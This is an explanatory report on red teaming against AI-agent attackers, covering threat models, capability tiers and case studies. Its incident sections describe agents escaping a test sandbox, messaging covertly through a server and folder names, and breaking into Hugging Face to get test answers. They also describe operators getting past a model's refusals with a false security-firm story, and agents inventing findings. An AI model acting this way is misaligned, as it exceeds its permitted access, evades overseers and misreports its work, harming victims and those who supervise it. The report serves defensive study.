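# Red Teaming Against Opponents Whose Abilities Are Unlike Any Human's

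## How do red teams describe an opponent?

A red team is a group that plays the opponent to test a plan, a system or an organisation. Armed forces use red teams to test war plans, companies and governments use them to test computer networks, and AI developers use them to look for dangerous behaviour in a model before releasing it. The University at Albany (2019) defines red teaming broadly, as any activity in which people simulate an adversary's decisions or behaviour, measure the results and use them to improve a defence.

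A red team needs a description of its opponent before it can play one. The methods for writing these descriptions were developed around human opponents, such as spies, soldiers, thieves and employees with a grudge. AI agents, which are programs that can plan and act with little supervision, now carry out parts of real attacks. They differ from people in at least three ways: they can run in thousands of copies at once, they do not tire, and they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Anyone who relies on red teaming results therefore has a practical reason to ask how much of red teaming depends on the opponent being human.

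### Threat models, personas and tiers

A threat model is a written account of who or what might attack, what they might target, and the means and routes they might use. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of the thing at risk, which may be a single piece of data or a whole environment.

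Red teams often describe an opponent through a persona, which presents an imagined attacker as a kind of person or group with motives, skills and resources. Personas come from software design, where a detailed portrait of one typical customer stops programmers from reinterpreting a vague "user" to suit themselves. *Here's Johnny* (Atzeni, Cameroni and colleagues, 2011) sets out a procedure for creating personas of attackers. It notes that the likelihood of an attack depends on who is attacking, because the preparations may put off an unskilled person, while a skilled one may have no interest in the target. Designers who know little about real attackers fall back on stereotypes, and can become overcautious by guarding against an imaginary super-hacker.

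The analysts started with evidence, mainly web pages recording judgments, pleas and sentences in online crime cases. They went through the text one sentence at a time and drew out small claims about the offenders, between 20 and 50 for each persona. They copied the claims onto sticky notes and sorted them into clusters on a whiteboard. They turned each cluster into a characteristic, listed with its evidence and a word such as "presumably" to show how sure they were. Finally, they wrote a portrait of each persona and added a photograph.

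The project, a platform for web applications called webinos, created six attacker personas. Frankie has few skills and uses tools that anyone can download. Gary is a former employee whose login still works. Irwin is a professional software developer who steals intellectual property. He was a bright and ambitious student, has a quiet sense of humour and does not respect contracts. The team left out professional hackers working for governments or organised crime, although they are dangerous, because accurate information about them is not generally available. Personas built this way can only be as accurate as the information about past offenders they are based on.

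A capability tier describes an opponent without a life story, by its place on a single scale from the least to the most capable attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises one such scale, the RAND Corporation's five steps from amateurs to the strongest state agencies. Tiers are attractive because a defender can pick one and design defences against it. A school, for example, may decide to keep out amateurs and accept that it could not hold off a foreign intelligence service.

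### Tests, and the record of past attacks

Testers can play the opponent in more or less depth. In a penetration test, authorised testers imitate real attacks to find ways round the security of an application, system or network. The US government's catalogue of security controls, in a passage reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8 Mappings*, lists time, resources and skills as examples of limits on the test, and all parties agree on rules of engagement before the work starts. A red team exercise has a wider aim, which NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes as trying to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes in realistic conditions. At a hospital, for example, the team would test whether it could stop the admission of patients, and software flaws would matter only as a means to that.

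Adversary emulation is a test in which the red team repeats the documented behaviour of a particular attacker. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes it from red teaming in a narrow sense, in which the team adopts an attacker's mindset without using intelligence about known attackers. Others use the words more loosely. NIST's *red team* entry, for example, defines a red team as "a group of people" authorised to emulate a potential adversary.

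A red team that emulates an attacker needs a record to copy from, usually MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques observed in real cyberattacks. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, drew up the first version in 2013 for exercises on its own network, in which one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. In the catalogue, a tactic is the attacker's reason for an action and a technique is the way of carrying it out. For example, Initial Access is the tactic of getting into a network. MITRE's *Initial Access* page lists techniques for doing this, including Phishing, in which the attacker sends deceptive messages to gain access to the victim's systems. Phishing has four sub-techniques, for attachments, links, messages through outside services and voice calls. The most detailed entries are procedures, the exact steps that a particular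 attacker took. Each known group also has a page listing the techniques and software that investigators have linked to it.

MITRE published the ATT&CK catalogue in 2015 with 96 techniques. By October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part that covers organisations' networks and cloud services listed 227 techniques under 15 tactics, along with 178 groups. The same release added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to the list of campaigns. Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, because it covers only known behaviour and defenders often cannot know every variant in advance.

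A kill chain puts the steps of an attack in order. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted the term from American military targeting and divided an intrusion into seven stages:

- reconnaissance, the choice and study of a target;
- weaponization, in which the attacker packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a PDF;
- delivery, often by email;
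- exploitation, when the code takes advantage of a flaw in the software or a mistake by the user;
- installation of a lasting back door;
- command and control, a channel through which the intruder directs the infected machine;
- actions on objectives, usually the theft of data.

An attacker has to get through every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by the same attackers over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery, then analyzed the failed attack and found an exploit (code that uses a software flaw) that nobody had seen before. In March the attackers changed their packaging and delivery route but reused the exploit, and at least one of the defenders' measures still worked. By June the defenders had defences at every stage from weaponization to command and control.

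### A test at a hospital

For example, a hospital with 3,000 employees might hire a security firm to test its network. The threat model would list what an attacker would most want (the patient records and the backups) and the likely ways in (staff email, the remote login page, and the suppliers who maintain the scanners).

The firm writes a persona based on reports of attacks on other hospitals. Colin is 31 and belongs to a gang of four that encrypts its victims' files and sells them the key. He buys stolen passwords and uses other people's tools. He knows Windows networks well but has never seen the software that runs a scanner. The gang can spend a few thousand dollars on each target, and it moves on to an easier one if nothing has worked after two weeks. The firm rates him "moderately skilled".

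The test plan is based on Colin. Three testers have ten working days. They will send phishing emails to 200 employees, call the help desk pretending to be a doctor who has lost a password, and try passwords from old leaks on the remote login page. In ATT&CK, the emails and the call fall under the technique Phishing, and the use of old passwords falls under Valid Accounts. If the testers get in, they will look for an administrator's password and try to reach the backups. The rules of engagement forbid them to encrypt anything or touch a machine connected to a patient.

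Nine employees type their passwords into the fake login page. The hospital also sends a prompt to the employee's phone at each login, which eight of the nine ignore and one approves. On the sixth day the testers find an administrator's password that works on every scanner workstation, and on the eighth they reach the backups. Monitoring software had raised an alarm on day three, but nobody read it. The testers recommend a login method that resists phishing, a different password for each workstation, and a barrier between the scanners and the backups. They also list what they left untested, reasoning that Colin would have left it too. They tried old passwords on 60 of the 3,000 accounts, and skipped an obscure maintenance program on the scanners because learning it would have taken weeks.

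In January 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tested a healthcare organisation's network for two weeks, one from outside and one from inside (*Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, 2023). The journalist Jill McKeon reported that the team found no significant weakness in the internet-facing systems during the first of these tests. According to the HIPAA Journal, the team working inside the network found reused passwords and a server without the patch for a well-known flaw. An intruder who had got that far could have taken over the organisation's whole domain, which is the set of accounts and machines it administers centrally. CISA recommended phishing-resistant logins for administrators and barriers between parts of the network.

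### What counts as an AI attacker

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that works towards a goal by taking an action, observing the result and choosing what to do next. By itself, the model only produces output such as text. The code and tools around it, called the scaffold, let it run commands, keep notes and share work with other copies. Each running copy is an instance. An operator who wants more work done starts more instances and pays for the computing.

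"AI red-teaming" usually means attacking an AI system to find its faults. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams should borrow the threat models and rules of engagement of cyber red teams. In a test against an AI attacker, by contrast, the AI is the opponent, and the target may be a hospital network with no AI in it.

People use the phrase "AI attacker" for three different situations. In the first, a person runs the attack and uses AI as a tool. Colin might ask a chatbot to write his emails in the style of the hospital's own notices, while he decides every step himself. This gives him uplift, the improvement in a person's performance from using an AI system. In the second, Colin picks the hospital and sets the ransom, and AI agents run the operation. They look for a way in, write the tools and decide what to try next, and he checks on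 them now and then.

An agent may also attack without anyone ordering it to, by acting outside its operator's instructions. For example, an agent that the hospital installed to manage appointments might start collecting passwords because they help it finish its work. Sinha and colleagues observe that the software itself is then the adversary, which departs considerably from existing threat models in cybersecurity, and they compare the problem to that of a malicious insider. The comparison fits the appointment agent because, like Gary, it already has a working login and does not need to phish anyone.

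In the strict sense, an AI attacker is one or more AI agents that choose and carry out most steps of an attack, whether or not a person set the goal. This includes the gang's agents and the appointment agent, but not Colin with his chatbot.

If Colin makes the decisions, a planner can place him in a capability tier and then allow for uplift, but if agents make them, the planner has to rank the agents. Researchers need human volunteers to measure uplift, whereas they can test an autonomous agent by itself. Some defences work on the person behind an attack, who may fear prison or want a quick profit. Agents that serve a gang still have such a person behind them, but the appointment agent does not, and it is unclear what to put under "motive" in its threat model.

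### The human limits that planners assume

Parallelism means running many instances at once. A human attacker can do only so much at a time, and a gang has to find, trust and pay its members, so planners expect few simultaneous attempts and treat a group's size as a sign of its strength. Hutchins and colleagues, who drew on intrusions that Lockheed Martin's response team saw between 2004 and 2010, noted that intruders had to operate their malicious software manually, with their "hands on the keyboard". They also held that attackers must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep an intrusion economical, and that this reuse lets defenders recognise them the next time. At the hospital, the limit on human labour made 60 accounts out of 3,000 seem a fair sample of what Colin would try.

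People also get tired, bored or busy with other things. Planners therefore assume the attacker will give up after a set period, and they use the testers' working days to represent how long he would persist. The length of that period can determine the result. CISA (2023) reported that in 2022 its red team got deep into the network of a large critical infrastructure organisation and had a viable plan for reaching one of its sensitive business systems, but the assessment ended before the team could complete it. Some AI developers also write a period into their safety policies. In one of the policies that Zhang collected, the company Magic imagines an attacker with the abilities of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing. An AI agent also has to stop when the money or computing runs out, but it does not stop because the work is tedious.

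The remaining limit comes from describing skill as a single level. People's abilities tend to come together. Someone who can find a new flaw in an operating system can almost certainly also read a network diagram and follow a written instruction. A planner can therefore infer a good deal from a word such as "expert" or from a level of education. Amazon's policy, in Zhang's collection, describes a cyber attacker with an "undergraduate level understanding" of the subject, and Microsoft's refers to experts with a PhD-level education in its discussion of chemical and biological weapons. The firm that wrote Colin's persona combined his knowledge of Windows and his ignorance of scanners into one rating, "moderately skilled", and chose its tests accordingly. But an agent with uneven skills might work out the scanner's maintenance program in an hour and then fail at something Colin would find trivial.

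## What have attacks run by AI agents looked like?

Between November 2025 and October 2026, investigators described four attacks carried out mostly by AI agents. A state-sponsored group ran one against about 30 organisations, and a ransomware attacker ran another against a single company. In the third, someone used an open-source hacking tool to probe organisations in Japan. In the fourth, which nobody ordered, agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers.

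### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic noticed that a group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

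People chose the targets. Their scaffold then split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own and gave them to instances of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing a client's defences.

The agents worked out what was running on each network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. They needed a person's approval before they exploited a weakness for the first time, used stolen passwords to move deeper into a network, or decided what data to take. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, the agents spent two to six hours copying and analysing a database, and the operator spent five to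 20 minutes.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. These peaked at several operations per second, faster than anyone could type commands, but that rate does not show how much planning the operators did outside their sessions with Claude. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is more cautious. Its paper *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* calls the agents "semi-autonomous" and notes that nobody outside knows what effect the campaign had.

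The agents also often exaggerated their findings and sometimes invented them. They reported stolen passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A planner who pictured a skilled human intruder would not expect these mistakes, since someone who can write a working exploit can normally tell whether a password works.

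The cover story worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and notifying the affected organisations. Its report doesn't mention any victim that had already noticed an intruder.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got out through a server that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help them solve the tests, and they broke in to get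 it.

OpenAI's staff set the task, and the agents chose the target and the method, so they resembled the hospital's appointment agent. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, played a smaller part.

The agents had started to cooperate two months earlier, which OpenAI had not planned. On 8 May one of them received a spreadsheet task that it could not complete without internet access. After trying for a long time, it attacked the package server. The attack failed but left a file there. On 12 May another agent, which needed a file it could not reach, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own, and the server became a message board where agents exchanged commands,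 passwords and results. After OpenAI restricted the server in early July, agents began writing their messages in folder names instead. They developed rules for addressing messages, sharing tools and settling conflicts.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents began running their own commands inside Hugging Face. In under 13 hours they went from a single worker (a program that processes datasets) to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. In total they ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

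Hugging Face, the target of the intrusion, published its own account of the same events on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions from a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The company later published a timeline, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions on each day from 9 to 13 July: 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. The busiest day, Saturday 11 July, averaged one action every 11 seconds, a rate that a person might keep up for a few minutes but not for 24 hours.

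Many of the agents' attempts failed. Hugging Face's systems refused some of their requests for wider access. Agents also replaced a trusted piece of software on OpenAI's package server with their own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. On 4 July, before the break-in, they had used the package server so heavily that it stopped working and set off an alert, which an intruder trying to stay hidden would have taken care to avoid.

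Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when an AI system that sorts security alerts linked several signals. Its staff then used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but safeguards blocked their requests because the requests contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that they could run on their own machines.

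OpenAI was slower, although it had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the package server as a message board. They advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders took the server offline after finding that agents had taken administrator control of it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alarm on 19 July. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

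Until then, Hugging Face had not known which model was behind the attack or what its goal was. The company had reported the intrusion to the police and described it as the work of the "agentic attacker" the industry had been predicting. To the company, an accident had looked like a deliberate attack. A defender who sees only the actions may be unable to tell whether a person with a motive is behind them.

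### A ransomware attack in under ten hours

In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (September 2026), Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack on an unnamed company. According to Unit 42, a person set the objectives and made the important decisions, and several agents worked in parallel to carry them out. The agents mapped the company's internal services, searched its code for passwords and took over the system where it kept its most sensitive keys. They used the results of each step to revise their plans.

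The attack took less than ten hours and used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques. Unit 42 estimates that human operators would have needed about two weeks. The firm that tested the hospital gave Colin, the imagined ransomware gang member, roughly that long. So agents working at this pace would have finished by the evening of the first day.

The agents did not need a previously unknown software flaw. They tried to plant back doors in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, but failed because the company had protected those files against unapproved changes. They did take over the company's own AI services for use in further attacks. This can shift some of the attacker's computing costs to the victim, so the number of attempts the attacker can make may grow during the attack. The attacker also had the agents leave behind an 80-page audit of the company's security, which included dozens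 of weaknesses they had exploited.

Some of the evidence for the AI's role comes from the attacker, who described the tools to Unit 42 during ransom negotiations and had reason to exaggerate. But the investigators also found parallel calls to several AI agents, files that agents used to pass information to one another, and scripts they judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. The two-week figure is less well supported because it rests on Unit 42's judgment of how fast people work, not on a trial with human testers. Unit 42 reports no mistakes by the agents and does not explain how the company discovered the attack.

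### CyberStrikeAI in Japan

In October 2026, researchers at TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, reported on three sets of servers that attackers had used to target Japanese organisations. The attackers had left the servers exposed, so the researchers could read their tools, target lists and command histories. *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) ("Not only ARTEX", a reference to another AI hacking tool) reports that the attackers relied on AI to very different degrees.

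The most automated of these attacks used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for penetration testing. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) explains that the platform divided the work among 44 agents, from the first search for weaknesses to the final report. The platform also produced fake login pages in Japanese. Over a short period in October, it checked at least 19 identifiable organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and filed a report on each in the same format, with an index of evidence. The agents may have broken into fewer organisations than they probed.

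The researchers do not know which model powered the agents. The target lists suggest that a person chose whom to attack, and the agents then worked through a fixed sequence of steps. If so, these agents had less freedom than the agents at Hugging Face, which picked their own target.

In another of the three cases, a person led the attack for 24 days and used a language model to help with planning and to write tools. In the third, an experienced operator ran at least six campaigns in ten months and used AI only to write tools and scripts. Only the CyberStrikeAI operation counts as an AI attacker in the strict sense, but the attackers got in by similar routes, through old systems and bad settings. TrendAI says AI has given attackers a larger workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", and they can now try thousands at once.

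### How the cases compare

The table sets the four cases against the three features that distinguish AI agents from people.

| Case | Who chose the target | Many copies | No fatigue | Uneven skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | Groups of Claude instances worked on several targets at once | Several operations per second at the peak; work continued across several days | Wrote working exploits but invented findings |
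| Hugging Face | The agents | Agents in separate tests shared notes, tools and passwords | About 17,600 actions in five days, including a weekend | Found unknown flaws but overloaded a server they were using |
| Unit 42's case | A person | Several agents in parallel, number not given | About two weeks' work in under ten hours | No mistakes reported |
| CyberStrikeAI | Probably a person | 44 agents; at least 19 organisations probed | Same procedure and report for each organisation | Not reported |

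Parallel work is the best documented of these. Investigators found direct traces of it in every case, such as the agents' messages to each other at OpenAI and the files on the exposed servers in Japan. They are less clear about its scale. CyberStrikeAI's 44 agents each had a part of the job, but that doesn't show how many ran at once, and neither Anthropic nor Unit 42 counts the instances. Some operations are small. In November 2026, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. That is far fewer than thousands of copies, though one person could hardly have covered so many targets alone.

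Investigators mostly infer from agents' speed that they don't tire, but speed isn't evidence of endurance. The ten-hour attack that Unit 42 investigated shows only that agents are fast, since a human team can also work for ten hours. The Hugging Face case is better evidence of persistence, because the activity went on for days and one agent had kept working on an impossible task in May. But OpenAI had trained the main model in that case to persist, and other models may give up sooner.

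The evidence is weakest for uneven skills. Agents made mistakes in some of these attacks, but a mistake only indicates an uneven profile if a person with the same strengths would have avoided it. GTG-1002's invented findings probably meet that standard. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports a more ambiguous example from an investigation by Dream Security. Agents found and mapped 21 connected systems without help, but when they reviewed the code of two sample projects, none of the problems they reported led to a confirmed exploit. The agents got in through flaws that ordinary testing could have found. They may have been bad at reviewing code, or the code may have had nothing in it to exploit. Researchers can settle such questions more easily on a cyber range, where they know which flaws are present.

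### Which attacks become public

An AI developer can see an attack only if the attacker uses its models. Anthropic acknowledges this in its account of GTG-1002, although it expects that attackers use other companies' models in similar ways. The same limit applies to its much larger study of 832 banned accounts. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer can see the attack, and investigators have to work from the traces the agents leave on the victim's network. The public record therefore probably overrepresents attacks that used commercial models.

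It also overrepresents careless attackers. TrendAI could describe CyberStrikeAI in detail because the operator had left a server open, and Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the group kept up its activity for so long. A quieter operation with fewer agents might have escaped notice, so these cases may make AI attackers seem noisier and clumsier than they are.

The organisations that publish these accounts have a stake in what they report. Unit 42 ends its report with an advertisement for its service against AI attacks, and a security firm gains little by writing about an attack in which AI made no difference. TrendAI partly corrected for this by publishing the two cases in which people did most of the work. AI developers face pressure in both directions, because describing a dangerous model advertises its abilities but also exposes the company to blame.

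The account of the Hugging Face case is the most reliable of the four, because several parties with different interests examined it. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research did their own unpaid investigation at OpenAI, and the maker of the package server published a separate disclosure. According to breached.company, these accounts agree with those of OpenAI and Hugging Face on the technical evidence. The evidence for each of the other three cases comes mainly from one company's investigation.

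Victims sometimes dispute what a security firm reports. *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策* (Sasaki, 2026), a paper for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, discusses a breach of Mexican government agencies that the firm Gambit Security investigated. Press reports in February 2026 said the agencies had lost the tax and residents' records of more than 195 million people. Mexico's electoral authority and the state of Jalisco, both named as victims, denied it, and by May the government had not published any details. This appears to be the breach that MITRE added to ATT&CK in October, so red teams could end up basing tests on a disputed account.

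Nobody knows how many attacks the published cases represent. TECH+'s *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports on a public archive that listed 354 security incidents involving AI agents between December 2024 and 22 September 2026. The archive's compilers had confirmed harm in 127 of them. The archive is broad enough to include incidents in which the agent was the victim of an attack.

The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) suggests a much larger number. Investigators found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used since October. Most held AI tools that search for weaknesses and steal configuration files. If those servers are typical, most attacks by AI agents are routine searches for badly protected systems, more like CyberStrikeAI than the break-in at Hugging Face.

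## Can an opponent with uneven skills be placed in a capability tier?

Some AI attackers are hard to place in a capability tier. CyberStrikeAI's operator used a tool that anyone could download, as a beginner would, but probed many organisations in a short time, which previously only a well-staffed group could have done.

### What the scales measure

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published one of the older scales in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). It has six tiers. Tier I attackers use code written by others, and Tier II attackers can write their own tools for publicly known flaws. Tier III attackers look for flaws that nobody else has found, and Tier IV attackers do the same in large, well-organised teams. Tier V states plant flaws in products before the victim receives them. Tier VI states combine hacking with spies,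 bribery and physical access, and can run many such operations at once. As an example from the top of the scale, the board describes how the Soviet Union hid transmitters in 16 electric typewriters at US diplomatic missions between 1976 and 1984.

These tiers combine the difficulty of an attacker's techniques with the number of operations the attacker can run. The Defense Science Board separates Tier III from Tier IV, and Tier V from Tier VI, mainly by scale. That makes sense if scale requires staff, because an organisation that can recruit hundreds of hackers can usually recruit some very good ones. CyberStrikeAI's operator had Tier I tools but a workforce closer to Tier IV's.

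Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND created a five-level scale of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on protecting trained AI models from theft. Each level describes an operation by the people, time and money behind it.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
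| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

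The scale is still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five definitions to the theft of research ideas.

Sandia National Laboratories, which does security research for the US government, developed a more detailed scale. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) rates an attacker on seven attributes: intensity (how much the attacker will risk), stealth, time, number of technical staff, knowledge of computers, knowledge of physical systems, and access to restricted places or networks. It then defines eight typical profiles, from Level 1, the most dangerous, to Level 8. An analyst assigns each real attacker to the most similar profile. According to Sandia's *Red Team Metrics* (2008), the lab's red teams also focused their newer models on threat levels instead of names such as "cyber terrorist".

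Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for estimating losses from attacks and accidents, ranks attackers by percentile. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, which defines the method's terms, describes *threat capability* as the force an attacker can probably apply, given their time, resources and technology. A defence's *resistance strength* is expressed as a percentile of that force, so a defence at the 70th percentile should hold against the weakest 70% of attackers. *Vulnerability* is the probability that the attacker's capability exceeds the defence's strength. Suppose an analyst places Colin, the ransomware gang member from the hospital test, somewhere between the 60th and 80th percentiles, with every value equally likely. Colin then has an even chance of getting past a defence at the 70th percentile.

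### The assumption behind a single scale

All of these scales reduce many abilities to one position. RAND calls its categories "monotonic", meaning that each includes all the capacities of those below it. It presents this as a simplification that allows rough comparisons, and advises readers to choose the category that fits best and adjust their defences where it doesn't fit.

The assumption has a precise form. Describe an attacker *a* by a list of skill levels (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), with one number for each thing an attack might require, such as writing an exploit or persuading a help desk to reset a password. Let T(a) be the attacker's tier. A defender can rely on the tiers alone only if the following holds for every pair of attackers *a* and *b*:

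**If T(a) > T(b), then aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every skill i.**

An attacker in a higher tier must be at least as good at everything as one in a lower tier. If more skill never lowers the chance of success, the stronger attacker is then at least as likely to succeed by any route, so a hospital that can keep out the stronger attacker does not need to think about the weaker one. But if the lower-tier attacker is better at even one thing, that attacker may be more dangerous on some routes.

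One attacker would rarely be ahead of another on every skill by luck. If their skills were unrelated and each attacker was equally likely to be ahead on any given skill, the chance that one of them would be ahead on all n skills is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1 in 16 for five skills and 1 in 512 for ten. Tiers are useful for human attackers because people who are strong in one skill tend to be strong in others, and a group that can pay one specialist can often pay several.

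Even so, Sandia's matrix breaks the condition for human attackers. Level 2 ranks above Level 3 but has medium knowledge of computers, while Level 3 has high knowledge. Three of the seven pairs of neighbouring levels have such a reversal. A planner who protects a computer network against Level 2 may therefore be unprepared for the supposedly weaker Level 3.

Duggan and colleagues also expect some regularities in any attacker. They expect that a group with only a few technical staff will not have high knowledge, because it has little capacity to share information or do research, and that a group with expert knowledge of computers will not be a novice with physical systems. These are reasonable guesses about people, but one person with a capable AI agent could be an exception to the first, and an agent that can write exploits but cannot do physical work may be an exception to the second.

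Suppose an analyst tries to place a swarm of several hundred instances that works for a week, much like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The swarm has expert knowledge of computers and gains administrator access, but it is noisy and has no physical skills. The analyst leaves out intensity, which Sandia measures by the willingness to risk prison or death. If each instance counts as a member of staff, the swarm fits Level 1, the most dangerous, and Level 8, the least dangerous, equally well. It matches each on three of the remaining six attributes, and matches no level in between on more than one. If the instances do not count as staff, Level 8 fits best.

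### Two attackers and two routes

To see what goes wrong when a planner ignores this, suppose Colin competes with an AI agent to reach the hospital's backups. The numbers below are invented, and each is the chance that the attacker succeeds at a step that needs the skill.

| Skill | Colin | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading the help desk | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Moving through the network unnoticed | 0.7 | 0.2 |
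| Working out unfamiliar software | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Writing an exploit | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.63 |

On average the agent is more skilled, so the planner puts it in a higher tier.

One route to the backups goes through the help desk. The attacker has to talk someone into resetting a password and then cross the network without setting off an alarm. The other goes through the scanners' maintenance program, which has a direct connection to the backups. The attacker has to work out how the program functions and then write an exploit for it. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so, if the steps are independent, the attacker's chance on a route is the product of the chances at each step:

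- **Help desk:** Colin 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56; agent 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.
- **Scanners:** Colin 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04; agent 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The hospital decides to prepare for the more capable attacker. It tests its network against the agent, finds the hole in the maintenance program and closes it. A second test shows that the agent now succeeds only one time in ten. The hospital wrongly concludes that it is also safe from anyone in a lower tier. Colin can still get in through the help desk more than half the time.

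Whether Colin or the agent ranks higher also depends on how the planner weights each skill in the average. If persuasion and stealth count double, Colin scores 0.58 and the agent 0.53, which reverses their order. No single set of weights suits both routes, so neither average is wrong.

The attackers can also work together. Suppose the maintenance program leads only to the scanners, so an intruder still has to cross the network unnoticed. The agent alone would then succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.16, and Colin alone with probability 0.03. If the agent breaks into the scanner and Colin takes over from there, they succeed with probability 0.57. The operators behind the GTG-1002 campaign did something similar when they checked the agents' findings for invented passwords. An agent's weakness therefore gives defenders little protection if a person can compensate for it at the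 right moment.

### AI agents and professional testers on the same network

Experiments can show whether real agents are as uneven as the one in this example. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gave ten professional testers and several AI agents the same target, the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines, and staff and students were using it at the time. Each professional received $2,000 and a student-level account, and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

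The team, based mainly at Stanford University, also built its own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model plans the work and hands tasks to sub-agents. A separate module checks each finding before submission. The researchers ran two versions for 16 hours each but counted only the first ten hours. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models from several companies as supervisors and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

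Participants scored between one and eight points for each valid flaw, depending on its severity, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit. Those who confirmed that a flaw existed but did not exploit it lost points instead of gaining them for the exploit. The scoring deliberately rewarded difficult work, whereas ordinary penetration tests and many real attackers favour easy flaws.

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second of the 15 ranked participants, with 95.2 points against the winner's 111.4. It reported 11 flaws, of which nine were valid. The GPT-5 version also reported 11, but only about half were valid, and it came seventh. GPT-5 also ran in two other scaffolds, which came 11th and last. The same model could therefore beat half of the professionals or none of them, depending on the scaffold (the code around it), so a planner cannot assign a model to a tier without knowing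 its scaffold.

Three other systems found nothing. Two refused the task, and the third got stuck while studying the network. The two that refused were scaffolds using the same models as ARTEMIS, and Lin and colleagues attribute the refusals to differences in scaffolding and prompts.

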